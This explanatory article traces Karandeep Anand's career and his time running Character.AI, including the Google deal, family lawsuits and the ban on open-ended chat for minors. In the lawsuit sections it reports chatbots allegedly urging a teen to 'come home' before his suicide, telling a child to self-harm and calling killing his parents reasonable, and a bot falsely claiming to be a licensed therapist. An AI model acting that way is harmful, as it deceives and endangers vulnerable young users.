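# Karandeep Anand: his career at Microsoft, Meta, Brex, Character.AI and Disney

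## Microsoft, Meta and Brex: Anand's career before Character.AI

Karandeep Anand has been chief technology officer of The Walt Disney Company since 2 October 2026. From June 2025 until September 2026 he was chief executive of Character.AI, a service on which people talk with AI characters, most of them made by other users. The service's legal owner, Character Technologies, Inc., filed for bankruptcy ten days after he started at Disney. Before Character.AI he spent 15 years at Microsoft, about six and a half at Facebook (which renamed itself Meta in October 2021) and more than three at Brex, which sells payment cards and expense software to businesses. Nearly all of that work was in product management, and most of the products were for companies rather than the public.

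Most published information about those years comes from Anand or his employers. When Brex hired him, it wrote that he had led "the product management strategy for Microsoft's Azure cloud and developer platform efforts". Product School's *Karandeep Anand*, a speaker biography from a company that trains product managers, uses almost the same words, so their agreement is weak evidence. Pages that Microsoft, Facebook and reporters published while he held the jobs are better evidence, and they tend to describe narrower jobs than the biographies do.

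### Microsoft

Anand has a computer science degree from the International Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) in Hyderabad, according to *Karandeep Anand Named Chief Technology Officer of The Walt Disney Company* (Mr. Daps, 2026). *Indian-origin exec, Karandeep Anand, to head FB tool Workplace* (2018), from the trade site exchange4media, reports that he specialised in databases and data mining, but places him at IIT Hyderabad, a different institution. This looks like a mistake, since The News Minute named IIIT the same month. He also studied at the Kellogg School of Management, an American business school, but neither exchange4media nor People Matters' *Karandeep Anand to head Workplace by Facebook* gives a date or a degree.

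He started at Microsoft as an intern in India and ended as a head of product management in Seattle, according to FinTech Futures' *US fintech Brex names Karandeep Anand as its first president*. People Matters gives his final title as "Partner-Director of Product Management"; "partner" here is a senior employee grade, not a stake in the firm. He left for Facebook in June 2015, so if he spent 15 years at Microsoft, he started around 2000.

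Anand's biographies stress his work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which lets customers rent computing power, storage and databases in Microsoft's data centres instead of running their own servers. In *Scott Guthrie*, a speech to developers for Microsoft, Guthrie (2014) described a strategy of combining "infrastructure as a service" with "platform as a service". Infrastructure customers rent machines and manage whatever runs on them, while platform customers supply only the application and Microsoft also manages the software underneath. Anand worked on the platform side.

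A product manager decides what a product should do, for whom, and what the engineers should build first. A head of product management sets those priorities across several products and manages the people who make the smaller decisions. Microsoft called the job "program manager", and Anand later told Product School that it was a technical role that involved a great deal of coordination. He said program managers wrote the specifications, then followed the product through release, marketing and sales.

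Windows Azure AppFabric is the product that contemporary evidence links to Anand by name. Microsoft's *Windows Azure AppFabric*, a notice about the product's June 2011 preview, lists him as Group Program Manager for AppFabric Platform Services. He had also recorded a talk on AppFabric, which Microsoft recommended in its *Introduction to Windows Azure AppFabric blog posts series*. According to that series, AppFabric was meant to solve the problem that developers had to install, configure and monitor each part of a business application separately. These parts usually included a web front end, a middle layer for the business logic and a database, and often outside services too.

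In *Introducing Windows Azure AppFabric Applications*, Anand (2011) explained how the new software would manage all the parts of an application as a single unit. The developer describes the parts and the links between them, and the tools save that description as a "composition model". A program called the Application Manager uses the model to install the whole application with one click, connect its parts, and gather the logs and performance figures in one place. When traffic grows, the developer increases the number of copies of whichever part needs them. The middle layer runs in the AppFabric Container, a large cluster of machines that many customers share.

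The post also shows the kind of decisions product managers make. The team built its tools as an extension of Visual Studio, the programming environment that Microsoft's developers already used, so that they would have less to learn. Developers could specify how many copies to run and how to divide the data, or let the software decide. They could add outside services such as PayPal to an application in the same way as Microsoft's own. Anand signed the post "for the AppFabric Team", so we can't tell which of these choices were his. This was a trial version with limited places, and Microsoft capped the number of copies because, as Anand joked, it was paying the bills. In the comments under Microsoft's *Announcing the Windows Azure AppFabric June CTP*, a developer asked about a programming interface that Anand had mentioned in a video, so he at least presented the product in public.

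None of this shows that Anand ran product strategy for all of Azure. Product School's *Brex President & CPO on embedding Product team into sales process* (2025) gives a narrower description that fits the evidence better: he headed product management for Azure's application and developer platforms. Brex's wording could also be accurate, because he stayed four more years after the AppFabric preview, long enough to have been promoted to a bigger role. Disney's more modest description, that he was part of the team that built Azure, is accurate in either case.

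### Facebook and Meta

Anand joined Facebook as a director in its infrastructure group, according to People Matters, and soon moved to consumer products and advertising. By late 2018 he was head of product for payments and for Marketplace, where Facebook users buy and sell things. The News Minute described his team as responsible for commerce across Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. exchange4media reported that he had also run two advertising products, Audience Network and Ad Solutions.

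Years later, he still used Marketplace as a teaching example. He told Product School that Facebook's staff noticed people using ordinary community groups to sell things to their neighbours. The company made a special kind of group for buying and selling, then moved that traffic into a separate tab, which by his account grew to more than a billion users. He concluded that a company can find its next product by watching how customers use the current one for other purposes. He said "we" throughout the story, so his own part in it is unclear.

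In December 2018 Facebook made Anand head of Workplace, a version of Facebook for use inside companies, with chat and video calls, which it had launched two years earlier. More than 30,000 organisations used it at the time, including Walmart and Spotify. At first he ran only the product side. According to Business Standard's *Facebook elevates Indian-origin executive Karandeep Anand to head Workplace*, he was in charge of the team of developers, engineers, researchers and data scientists, while Julien Codorniou, already a vice president, kept sales and partnerships.

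By the following September he was "VP and Head of Workplace", according to Facebook's recruiting article *Building Connected Companies Across the Globe With Workplace* (2019). In it, he argued that office software had fallen behind what people had at home. More than two billion people already knew how to use Facebook's tools, so companies could give staff a private version. His example was a Starbucks chief executive who broadcasts live in English to employees in Mexico who speak only Spanish. Facebook had already dealt with that problem for celebrities and their followers, and could now sell the solution to employers.

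Workplace grew quickly under Anand, though it is hard to say how much of that was his doing. *Facebook Workplace just hit a big milestone* (Vanian, 2020) reported 5 million paid users in May 2020, up 67% in seven months, which implies about 3 million the previous autumn. Those months included the start of the pandemic, when employers suddenly needed software for people working at home. Facebook reported 7 million a year later in *Workplace Reaches 7 Million Paid Subscribers* (2021), but Anand may have changed jobs by then. He was still head of Workplace in Webex Ahead's *Facebook Workplace on the future of leadership*, an interview from when companies were planning their return to the office. He was vice president of business products by September 2021, according to Reuters' *Facebook launches new messaging, business tools for brands* (2021).

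Business products are the tools companies use to find and talk to customers on Facebook's apps. The launch that Reuters covered included a button for a company's Instagram profile that lets shoppers message the company on WhatsApp. Brex said Anand's group served more than 200 million businesses, but didn't say how many of them paid Meta. Anand told Product School that his team was "like 3000 people". Product School's biography for the same interview gives the same number, which probably came from him too.

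Later accounts disagree about how long he stayed at Meta. Paul's *Brex Names a New Product Chief Alongside $300 Million Funding Round* gives six years, FinTech Futures "more than six", Product School six and a half, and a Brex release about an award he won "almost seven". He started in June 2015 and moved to Brex in January 2022, which makes it about six and a half years. The Brex release makes a more serious error in saying that he spent all that time leading the business products division, since he had worked on infrastructure, Marketplace and Workplace first.

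His last title varies as well. FinTech Futures gives it as "vice president, head of business products", close to what Reuters printed when he held the post. The Disney account gives "Vice President of Ads & Business Products". The job may have grown in his final months, or someone may have added his earlier advertising work to the title. The Reuters version has the best claim to accuracy because it dates from the time.

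### Brex

Brex began in 2017 with a corporate card for start-ups. It announced Anand's appointment as chief product officer together with a $300 million funding round that valued the company at $12.3 billion. Both were meant to help Brex sell customers more than a card. Paul reports that Henrique Dubugras, then co-chief executive, told TechCrunch that Anand was a "unique hire" because he understood both engineering and customers.

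Anand said in a 2023 podcast with Products That Count, an organisation for product managers, that he moved because he wanted more direct impact, speed and accountability than a large company could give him. He told Product School that he had gone from a headcount of some 3,000 to about 25, and liked the change because he could go back to building the product. He gave both explanations while promoting Brex, so he had a reason to speak well of the job. But he had expressed a similar preference in 2019, when he praised Workplace as a business that his team could run independently, with Facebook acting as the venture capitalist.

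Anand's main product at Brex was Empower, a platform for managing company spending that came out in 2022. Brex called him "instrumental" in the launch. Anand told Products That Count that large customers such as DoorDash needed a whole system for submitting and approving expenses, which Brex had to build from scratch. He said Brex shipped a product within seven months and hundreds of companies adopted it.

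As Brex turned towards large companies, it stopped serving traditional small businesses and kept only fast-growing start-ups and enterprises. It also laid off staff while hiring people who had sold software to large companies. Anand defended these changes as "responsible growth". He said his time at Meta had taught him to tell good growth from bad, and that a company should want only growth that fits its purpose and its customers' long-term interests.

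In 2023 Anand became Brex's first president and kept charge of product strategy. He also took over sales, marketing and customer success, whereas heads of product who want a bigger job usually take over engineering. He reasoned that a good product manager already spends much of the week talking to customers, and told FinTech Futures that he wanted a stronger "feedback loop" between the people who build products and the people who sell them. (The transcript of his Product School interview calls him "president and CEO", evidently a mishearing of "CPO"; he never ran Brex.) The Information reported that Brex had 1,100 employees in November 2024, down from 1,400 a year earlier. During that year, two senior executives left and Dubugras moved from co-chief executive to chairman.

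By then Anand had reorganised Brex around his strong views on how product managers should work. Each of the company's five lines of business, including travel and bill payment, had one product manager, who was responsible for its revenue and customer losses as a chief executive would be. Anyone who built a new feature had to sell it personally to the first 25 customers. He thought this stopped people from building technology for its own sake, and that the sales team should not have to find out whether customers wanted a feature.

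He also cut the product team by half in January 2024. He told Product School that Brex then grew faster, shipped more and had happier customers than in the previous two years, partly because small teams move faster and partly because AI tools now handled the tedious work. He estimated that the tools could cut the time spent going through customer calls and feedback from four hours a day to 20 minutes. He gave no figures for growth or customer satisfaction, and he was judging his own decision. Brex also changed its customer base and sales organisation over much the same period, so any improvement is hard to credit to the smaller team.

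FinTech Futures credits Anand with helping to develop and launch Brex Assistant, the company's flagship AI product. In the Product School interview, he was most interested in a harder task, closing a company's books at the end of the month, where mistakes can cause trouble with auditors or the tax authorities. Brex's software reviewed past transactions and proposed rules for sorting new ones, and an accountant accepted or rejected each rule. As a hypothetical example, he said that if the suggestions were 70% right the first time and 90% the next, the accountant would gradually come to check only the exceptions. He compared the process to a driver taking one hand off the wheel of a self-driving car, and later the other.

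He was still at Brex when he took on a side role as an adviser to the board of Character.AI.

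## How Anand came to lead Character.AI

Anand started advising Character.AI in about September 2024, a few weeks after both of its founders left for Google. Noam Shazeer, the chief executive, and Daniel De Freitas, the president, had founded the company in 2021 after working at Google, where they built a chatbot that Google declined to release to the public. Shazeer also co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and other large language models. After Shazeer left, Character.AI went more than ten months without a permanent chief executive.

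### The founders and the Google licensing deal

Shazeer and De Freitas wanted to build more than an entertainment service. Goldman (2024), in *Google’s hiring of Character.AI’s founders is the latest sign*, cites a 2022 company blog post about a personal AI that would be "always available to help you with anything". In 2023 Shazeer told Forbes he was betting on new models to bring the company closer to artificial general intelligence, which Goldman describes as AI that can do an important task at least as well as a human.

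This plan meant training its own models, which takes a great deal of computing power, mostly rented. In March 2023, investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put in $150 million and valued the company at $1 billion, although it had no revenue. That September, it was reportedly discussing another investment, rumoured to be from Google, at a valuation of more than $5 billion, but the round never happened.

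Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on compute in 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which takes the figure from 404 Media's report on a declaration in the bankruptcy case. The company's monthly revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million, less than 40% of that compute bill.

On 2 August 2024 the company announced its agreement with Google. Cai (2024), in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*, reported that Google received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language model technology. Google also rehired both founders. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, in the AI newsletter The Batch, adds that 30 of the company's researchers, out of about 130 employees, went with them to work on Google's Gemini models. Shazeer became one of Gemini's technical leads and stayed until 2026, when he announced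 that he was leaving for OpenAI.

Google paid a reported $2.7 billion. Investors in Character.AI received $88 a share, about two and a half times the earlier price according to The Batch. This is consistent with the $2.5 billion valuation that Bloomberg reported for the buyout, since the 2023 round had valued the company at $1 billion. It is less clear who owned the company afterwards. CosmicTaco's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, an anonymous digest of a Financial Times interview, reports that the company used Google's money to buy out its investors and then distributed ownership among employees. The source is weak, but its account is consistent with Google's statement that it holds no stake. If the account is correct, employees had more to gain or lose financially than any venture capitalist from the choice of the next chief executive.

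Character.AI kept its name, service, users and the models it had already trained. Most of the staff also stayed, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. But the roughly one quarter who left were the people the company would have needed most to carry out the founders' plan.

### Dominic Perella's interim leadership

Dominic Perella, the company's general counsel and a former long-time Snap executive, became interim chief executive the same day. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) describes a staff retreat in Napa, California, a few days later, where about 100 employees questioned him about the company's future. They had known him only as the company's lawyer, and he came prepared for them to yell at him.

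His answer was to spend less on building models and more on the product. The company explained the change in August 2024, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In pre-training, usually the most expensive stage of building a model, the model learns general language ability from a very large amount of text. In post-training, developers adjust that model for a particular use, such as staying in character through a long conversation. Character.AI had originally done both because its founders were aiming at "personalized superintelligence". By 2024 many pre-trained models were available from other developers, so the company planned to use more of those "alongside our own" and put its effort into post-training and new features.

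The Batch went further and reported that Character.AI would stop developing its own models altogether, and would use open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download and adapt. Perella's own account falls somewhere between the two. EM360Tech, summarising his interview with the Financial Times, wrote that the company had "largely abandoned" building large language models. He blamed the cost, saying "It got insanely expensive to train frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones. (Benzinga's *After Google's $2.7B Acquisition Of Founders And Staff* has a headline about the company moving away from chatbots, but the article under it reports the opposite: chatbots were what Perella wanted to concentrate on.)

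In September 2024, Perella told staff in messages seen by The Information that user growth had slowed sharply, partly because of the new school year. This explanation implies that many users were in school. Some employees were already worried about the service's effect on children, and by the end of the year parents had filed two lawsuits and the Texas attorney general had opened an investigation. Anand began advising the company during these months.

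### The antitrust inquiry

In the United States, companies usually have to notify the government before a large acquisition and wait while officials decide whether it would harm competition. Hiring a company's staff and taking a non-exclusive licence to its technology generally doesn't require this review, because nobody acquires the company. In *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots*, Sisco (2025) reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the agreement this way to avoid a formal review. He cited people who knew about the confidential inquiry. The department can challenge a deal it thinks is anticompetitive even if the deal did not need a review.

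Google replied that it had "no ownership stake" and that Character.AI remained a separate company. Sisco noted that nobody had accused Google of wrongdoing in the inquiry, which was at an early stage and might not lead to any action. Google had particular reason to expect scrutiny because federal courts had recently ruled that it held illegal monopolies in online search and advertising technology. In the search case, the Justice Department was also asking for power to review any AI acquisition by Google, however small.

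Microsoft had hired much of the start-up Inflection in a similar deal, and Amazon had done the same with Adept. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, describes these "reverse acquihires" as a way to obtain a start-up's key people and technology without buying the company outright. In a February 2026 letter to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal argued that the practice "appears to be a tactic to evade antitrust scrutiny". They wanted the agencies to block or reverse deals that were effectively mergers, and warned of higher prices and less innovation.

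Whether the objection applies to Character.AI depends on what would have happened without Google. The company gave up most of its model-building after the deal, so Google had one fewer potential competitor. But Perella said the company could not afford to keep building models, and the failed funding round and the compute bills support his claim. Google may have removed a rival, or paid well for the technology and staff of a company that was about to give up anyway. The public evidence doesn't settle this, and no court had to decide it. The law firm Mintz (2026) found little public guidance or litigation on such AI deals as of February 2026.

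Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, calls these arrangements "hackquisitions" and thinks they have been a disaster. His argument is stronger for the companies left behind than for the investors, who more than doubled their money in this deal.

### Nine months as a board adviser

Character.AI announced Anand's appointment on 20 June 2025 (Ellis, 2025, *Character.AI Appoints Karandeep Anand as New CEO*). According to the announcement (reproduced in People Matters, *Character.AI names Karandeep Anand as CEO*), he had been a board adviser for the previous nine months. This suggests he started in about September 2024, roughly seven weeks after the Google licensing deal.

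A board adviser counsels a company's directors without being one of them or running the company, so an executive can do it alongside a full-time job, as Anand did. The Information's chart of Brex's staff listed him as president in November 2024. Product School published an interview with him as Brex's president in 2025, although it may have recorded the conversation earlier. The Character.AI announcement in June 2025 described Brex as his most recent position. He therefore left Brex between November 2024 and June 2025, after working for both companies for at least two months.

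The announcement credits him with "a key role" in shaping product strategy and user experience. In a letter to users, Anand wrote more modestly that he had "recently been helping and advising the team", which suggests that he dealt with the people building the service as well as the board. Neither account names a decision he influenced. While he was an adviser, the company introduced a separate model for users under 18 in December 2024 and games the following month, but the announcement doesn't connect him with either. It would be unfair to hold him responsible for how the service worked in those months, though he took the top job knowing the product and its problems much better than an outsider would have.

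### The appointment and its aims

Perella, who had been handling the company's legal troubles, stayed on as chief legal officer and senior vice president of global affairs. According to the announcement, Anand would be in charge of long-term strategy and of expanding the user community "to help shape the future of entertainment". A later speaker biography for the MWC Barcelona conference also lists video generation, new business partnerships and finding ways to make money among his responsibilities.

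His letter to users was much more specific. He listed changes that he said were coming within 60 days, which would have been by about 19 August:

- Better memory and better models overall. Characters tended to lose track of earlier conversation, and the research team was refining models that he called "open source" to improve this.
- A less "overbearing" filter. He wrote that the app too often blocked things that were "perfectly harmless".
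- Better tags and search, so that users could find newer characters.
- More control over one's own characters, including a way to archive them.
- More openness about what the company allowed when people created characters. He wanted this to prevent "shadowbans", in which a service hides someone's work without telling them.

He also promised easier tools for making characters that could interact in audio and video, some of which were already available. He committed to launching "all of that this summer", but it is unclear whether he meant everything in the letter or only the 60-day list. The difference matters because a better search page is far easier to deliver than characters "inhabiting new worlds".

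Most of these, as Anand said, were requests from existing users. Starting with what customers wanted was consistent with his approach at Brex, where he had made product managers sell new features to customers in person. The letter's only mention of safety was a bracketed assurance, in the passage about relaxing the filter, that the company cared deeply about it.

### The case for a product executive

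Character.AI said it chose Anand for his "proven track record of scaling industry-leading consumer products", and gave Brex as the most recent example. The description is odd because he had worked mostly on products for businesses, including at Brex. The announcement left out Facebook Marketplace, his best consumer credential.

A better argument for choosing Anand was that Character.AI needed income more than it needed a famous researcher. It had stopped competing to build the most advanced models, and such a researcher would have had little to do there without a budget for training them. Its remaining technical work was to adapt other developers' models cheaply and well, which its research team could do under a chief executive who was not a researcher. Futurism, drawing on a WIRED report, wrote that Character.AI had always struggled to generate revenue. Anand had worked on advertising, payments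 and sales, and had reorganised a company around a narrower set of customers. He had also spent nine months learning Character.AI's product.

But product skill might not have been enough. Goldman had pointed out in 2024 that chatbot companions seemed to have few barriers to entry, since many start-ups offered them. If Character.AI used the same open-weight models as its competitors, it had given up one of the few things they couldn't easily copy. Futurism argued that the move away from in-house models undercut the company's original promise. Anand's first promise to users, better memory, also still depended on research. He had little time to prove the sceptics wrong because of the company's finances. Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau reported in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* that within about two months of his appointment, the company's leaders were discussing a sale with potential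 buyers and bankers.

Critics concerned about children objected early on that Character.AI let users create chatbots of Adolf Hitler and Saddam Hussein. After the company tightened its filters, Goldman reported, they asked whether teenagers should be making friends with chatbots or using them as therapists at all. The Texas parents who sued in December 2024 went further, asking the court to shut the platform down until the company had dealt with the alleged dangers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New Lawsuits Targeting Personalized AI Chatbots Highlight Need for AI Quality Assurance*.

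Anand's promise about the filter could be compatible with some of this. A filter can mistakenly block harmless messages or let harmful ones through. A more accurate filter can reduce both errors, while a more lenient one blocks fewer harmless messages but lets more harmful ones through. Anand didn't explain which he meant, and parents had good reason to want to know.

The disagreement about memory is harder to resolve. Megan Garcia (2025), who sued Character.AI after her son's death, told a Senate committee that September that chatbot companies had designed their products to hook children, with human-like mannerisms, constant validation, long conversations and a "sophisticated memory" that builds a psychiatric profile of the child. Anand had put better memory first on his list because users wanted characters that remembered them. Better memory clearly helps an adult writing a long story.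 Garcia objects that it also makes it harder for a lonely teenager to stop, and that a better product would worsen the problem.

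## Anand's case for Character.AI as chief executive, and his critics

Anand saw the product that Garcia was suing over as a new kind of entertainment and defended it as such throughout his 15 months as chief executive.

### Creating instead of watching

Anand mainly compared Character.AI with social media. He told CNN in July 2025 that he wanted people to make up stories and conversations with AI characters instead of consuming "brain rot". A role-play on Character.AI depends on what the user writes, so two people who start with the same character end up with different stories. He thought this could be a more powerful form of personal entertainment than anything social media had produced in ten years, or television before it.

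Anand was still making the argument in February 2026, when he said on the sidelines of a conference in India that the new generation was no longer happy to consume content passively, according to ThePrint's *AI safety can’t be an afterthought. It must be built into platforms* (2026). A few months later, in themediabrain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, he said the company was what would result if "Roblox, TikTok, and Wattpad had a baby". People build their own games on Roblox, post short videos on TikTok and publish amateur fiction on Wattpad. He also argued that film studios could make money by working with Character.AI, because more people take part in the fandom around a franchise than see the original, and that activity is usually out of the studios' reach. He needed the studios' goodwill because users had already made characters based on other companies' films, including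 Disney's.

The comparison with social media works well for an adult writing a long fantasy story. It is less convincing for some other characters CNN found, including romantic partners and a "Therapist" that called itself a "licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy) but carried a disclaimer that it was neither a real person nor a licensed professional. Someone who confides in a character like that is an active participant but probably isn't making up a story.

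TIME reported in November 2025 that more than 6 million people used Character.AI every day, for an average of 70 to 80 minutes. These figures don't show whether users were typically absorbed in a story or found it hard to stop. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, warned of "potentially unhealthy attachments" that could interfere with human relationships. It said AI characters might help with loneliness, but considered the evidence weak.

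### Models, video and advertising

In August 2025, Anand told WIRED that the company "gave up" on its founders' hopes of building artificial general intelligence, Futurism reported. The company was adapting open-weight models, as it had begun to do under Perella. Anand later told themediabrain that the Google licensing deal had given the company "insane clarity" about focusing on entertainment.

Anand had promised users better models within 60 days of taking over, but some of the keenest disliked the newer ones. 404 Media described a thread that the company's employees had opened about one of these models, PipSqueak 2. It drew about 1,000 comments, nearly all hostile, and the most popular one called the model "way over dramatic". Angry users are more likely than satisfied ones to post in such a thread, so the comments can't show what most users thought.

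The company also added ways to use characters without chatting to them. *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, a TechCrunch interview with Anand reprinted by BusinessGhana, lists three features from June 2025. AvatarFX turned a still image into an animated video, Scenes let users enter ready-made storylines, and Streams let two characters interact. In August the company added the Community Feed, where users shared what they had made.

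It is unclear how much of this was Anand's idea. He said in October that the company had been building these experiences for almost seven months, which puts the start around March or April, when he was still a board adviser. The feed is more likely to have been his idea, since he had told CNN it was one of his priorities, along with attracting more people to create characters. He also told CNN that staff had spent a long time "red teaming" the video tool, or attacking it themselves to find out how others might misuse it. In the tool's first days, users tried unsuccessfully to make fake videos of Elon Musk and other well-known people.

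Character.AI began running advertisements in mid-2025. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, cites a sworn declaration in the bankruptcy case that July was the first full month of advertising and that the company worked with several advertising networks. Rijo's account of the declaration doesn't identify who made the decision, though Anand, who had run advertising products at Facebook, would have been an obvious person to push for it. Advertising also gave the company a new reason to keep people on the app longer, when critics were already complaining that they stayed too long.

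By September 2026 the company was promoting Books, Comics and Series in *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026). Series offered very short dramas made by studios, which are much closer to ordinary television than to the entertainment Anand had described in 2025.

### The families' lawsuits

Garcia sued in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide earlier that year. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Garcia alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards to stop him from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, and that the relationship made him withdraw from his family. She also alleged that the service did not respond adequately when he began to write about harming himself. According to court documents, he was messaging the chatbot in the moments before his death,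 and it encouraged him to "come home" to it.

Two months later, two families in Texas sued over children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot told one of the children to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). More parents sued in September 2025, some after a child's suicide and others over severe harm, including sexual abuse.

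Garcia's legal argument was that the product itself was dangerously defective, according to Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article. This claim went beyond the terrible messages one chatbot had produced. If she was right, filtering out those messages would not have solved the problem, because the product's design would still have dangerously encouraged a child to treat the character as a companion.

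Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. Anand was not a defendant, and he stressed to TIME that her case predated his time as chief executive. This is a fair point about his responsibility for the death, but it has less bearing on whether the product was still dangerous in the summer of 2025, when he ran the company.

### What Anand said about filters and minors in summer 2025

When Anand took over, Character.AI let anyone who said they were 13 or older chat with its characters, and did not ask for proof. Since Garcia sued, the company had added a pop-up directing users who mentioned suicide or self-harm to a helpline, a more restricted model for under-18s, and an optional weekly email to parents about their teenager's activity. Anand told CNN that he was confident in these improvements but that the company could "never let the guard off".

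Anand also explained what he had meant by a less "overbearing" filter, giving the example of vampire fan fiction, where the filter might block any mention of blood. He wanted the model to get better at using context to distinguish a vampire story from a real threat, which suggests he wanted a more accurate filter, not simply a more lenient one.

Online safety advocates had meanwhile been testing the service with accounts registered to minors. In September the Heat Initiative and its partners reported logging hundreds of harmful interactions in those tests, including violence and sexual exploitation. The company told Mashable that it had reviewed the findings and adjusted some of the classifiers that detect forbidden content. It also said that some of the conversations the advocates objected to had not broken its rules. A more accurate filter would not have blocked those conversations.

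Anand's weakest argument that summer was about emotional attachment. He told WIRED in August that AI characters were very rarely "a true replacement for any human". He said that because the app labelled everything as role-play, "you will never start going deep into that conversation" believing the character was an actual companion. In *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*, Harrison Dupré contrasts these remarks with the company's decision two months later to ban minors, and calls the change a "180-degree turn".

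By February 2026, Anand seemed to accept that people can become attached to a character even when they know it is artificial. He told ThePrint that people also form attachments to characters in films and television, and that AI deepens the relationship because the character appears to respond. He gave this as a reason for safety rules, which he thought companies as well as governments should set because AI changes faster than policy. This was a much better account of the risk than the one he gave WIRED.

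### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. TIME credits the decision to Anand. The company would first limit minors to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit in stages to zero.

Silberling (2025), in *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*, reported on 25 November that minors could no longer chat with the characters at all. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes a slower change that began in the United States on 24 November and then spread to other countries. The bankruptcy declaration also states that the company restricted minors over "several months" from October. The most likely explanation is that the company met its deadline in the United States and took longer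 elsewhere.

The ban depended on knowing who was under 18. The company planned several layers of checks:

- Its own software would estimate a user's age from behaviour, including chats, and from connected accounts. A verified adult account on another service would count as evidence.
- Persona, an identity verification company, would provide further checks.
- If these failed, the company would fall back on facial recognition and identity documents. Users who thought the system had misjudged their age could prove it through an outside firm, which would handle the documents.

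Minors kept the video tools, Streams and the feed. They also got Stories, in which a user picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as a structured plot unfolds. Their old chats stayed on the service, and they could use them to make short audio and video stories. Anand said violent or sexual passages the filters had missed would not carry over. The company also said it would fund an independent nonprofit, the AI Safety Lab, to work on safety in AI entertainment, but did not say how much it would give, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* (2025).

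Anand expected to lose users. About 10% of the service's roughly 20 million monthly users were under 18, and he told TechCrunch that earlier protections had already driven away many of the teenagers. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the states later counted 2.1 million accounts registered to minors among 21 million in the United States. That is also 10%, but children who had lied about their age would have been counted as adults. Some teenagers both resented and welcomed the ban. Silberling quotes one who wrote on Reddit that they were "so mad" but that "my addiction might be over finally".

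The families' lawyers disagreed about the value of the change. Matthew Bergman, who represented several of them, said he had not seen a company take responsibility this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Garcia said the age checks were "meaningless" unless the company explained how they would work. Meetali Jain, another of the lawyers, called the ban a "good first step" but asked how the checks would protect privacy and how suddenly losing a character would affect a child who depended on it. The falling daily limit partly addressed the second question, though it gave children only a month to adjust. Her most serious objection was that the features which create dependence remained for adults.

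### Safety choice or response to pressure

The company's announcement cited news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers, "even when content controls work perfectly". SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens* (2025) quotes the company as saying it had also listened to safety experts and parents. Anand told Mashable that the ban was "the right thing to do" because nobody knew the long-term effects of chatbots on teenagers, and denied that he was responding to specific safety concerns. He told TIME that the timing had nothing to do with the lawsuits. He pointed instead to research by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users, and to OpenAI's recent acknowledgement that long conversations can become unpredictable.

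Critics thought the lawsuits were the obvious explanation. Harrison Dupré noted that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits or cite any internal safety research. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) accepted that safety may have played a part, but thought the timing suggested "something more pragmatic". Jain said the company was following an old pattern in the technology industry of launching products quickly and making small changes after they have hurt people.

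A good deal had happened in the eight weeks before the announcement:

- In September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children. Character.AI was one of them.
- In the middle of September, more families sued.
- In October California became the first state to regulate companion chatbots. Its law requires them to disclose that they are artificial and to prompt minors to take a break every three hours.
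- On 28 October Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

The Senate bill probably didn't cause the decision, because the company announced a detailed plan the next day. Garcia's suit can't by itself explain the timing, since she had filed it a year earlier. The new suits and the federal inquiry fit the dates better. But the research Anand cited was also recent, and the company had been working on alternatives to chat since the spring. This supports his claim that he already wanted to move away from chat, though it doesn't show that he planned to remove chat for any users.

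The two explanations can also both be partly true. The company gave regulators' questions as a reason, so the critics were right about at least part of the pressure. A company that believes a feature may be harming children has both a moral and a legal reason to remove it. It counts in Anand's favour that he was giving up users while the company was losing money, although he gave up fewer than he would have before so many teenagers left. The pressure probably determined when he acted, but it would take internal emails or testimony to establish how far it also determined whether he acted.

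Anand told Mashable that complaints from users would not change his mind about the ban, but he told TIME he was "pretty sure" the company would bring typed chat back for minors once the technology was safer. State attorneys general later objected that the restrictions were voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

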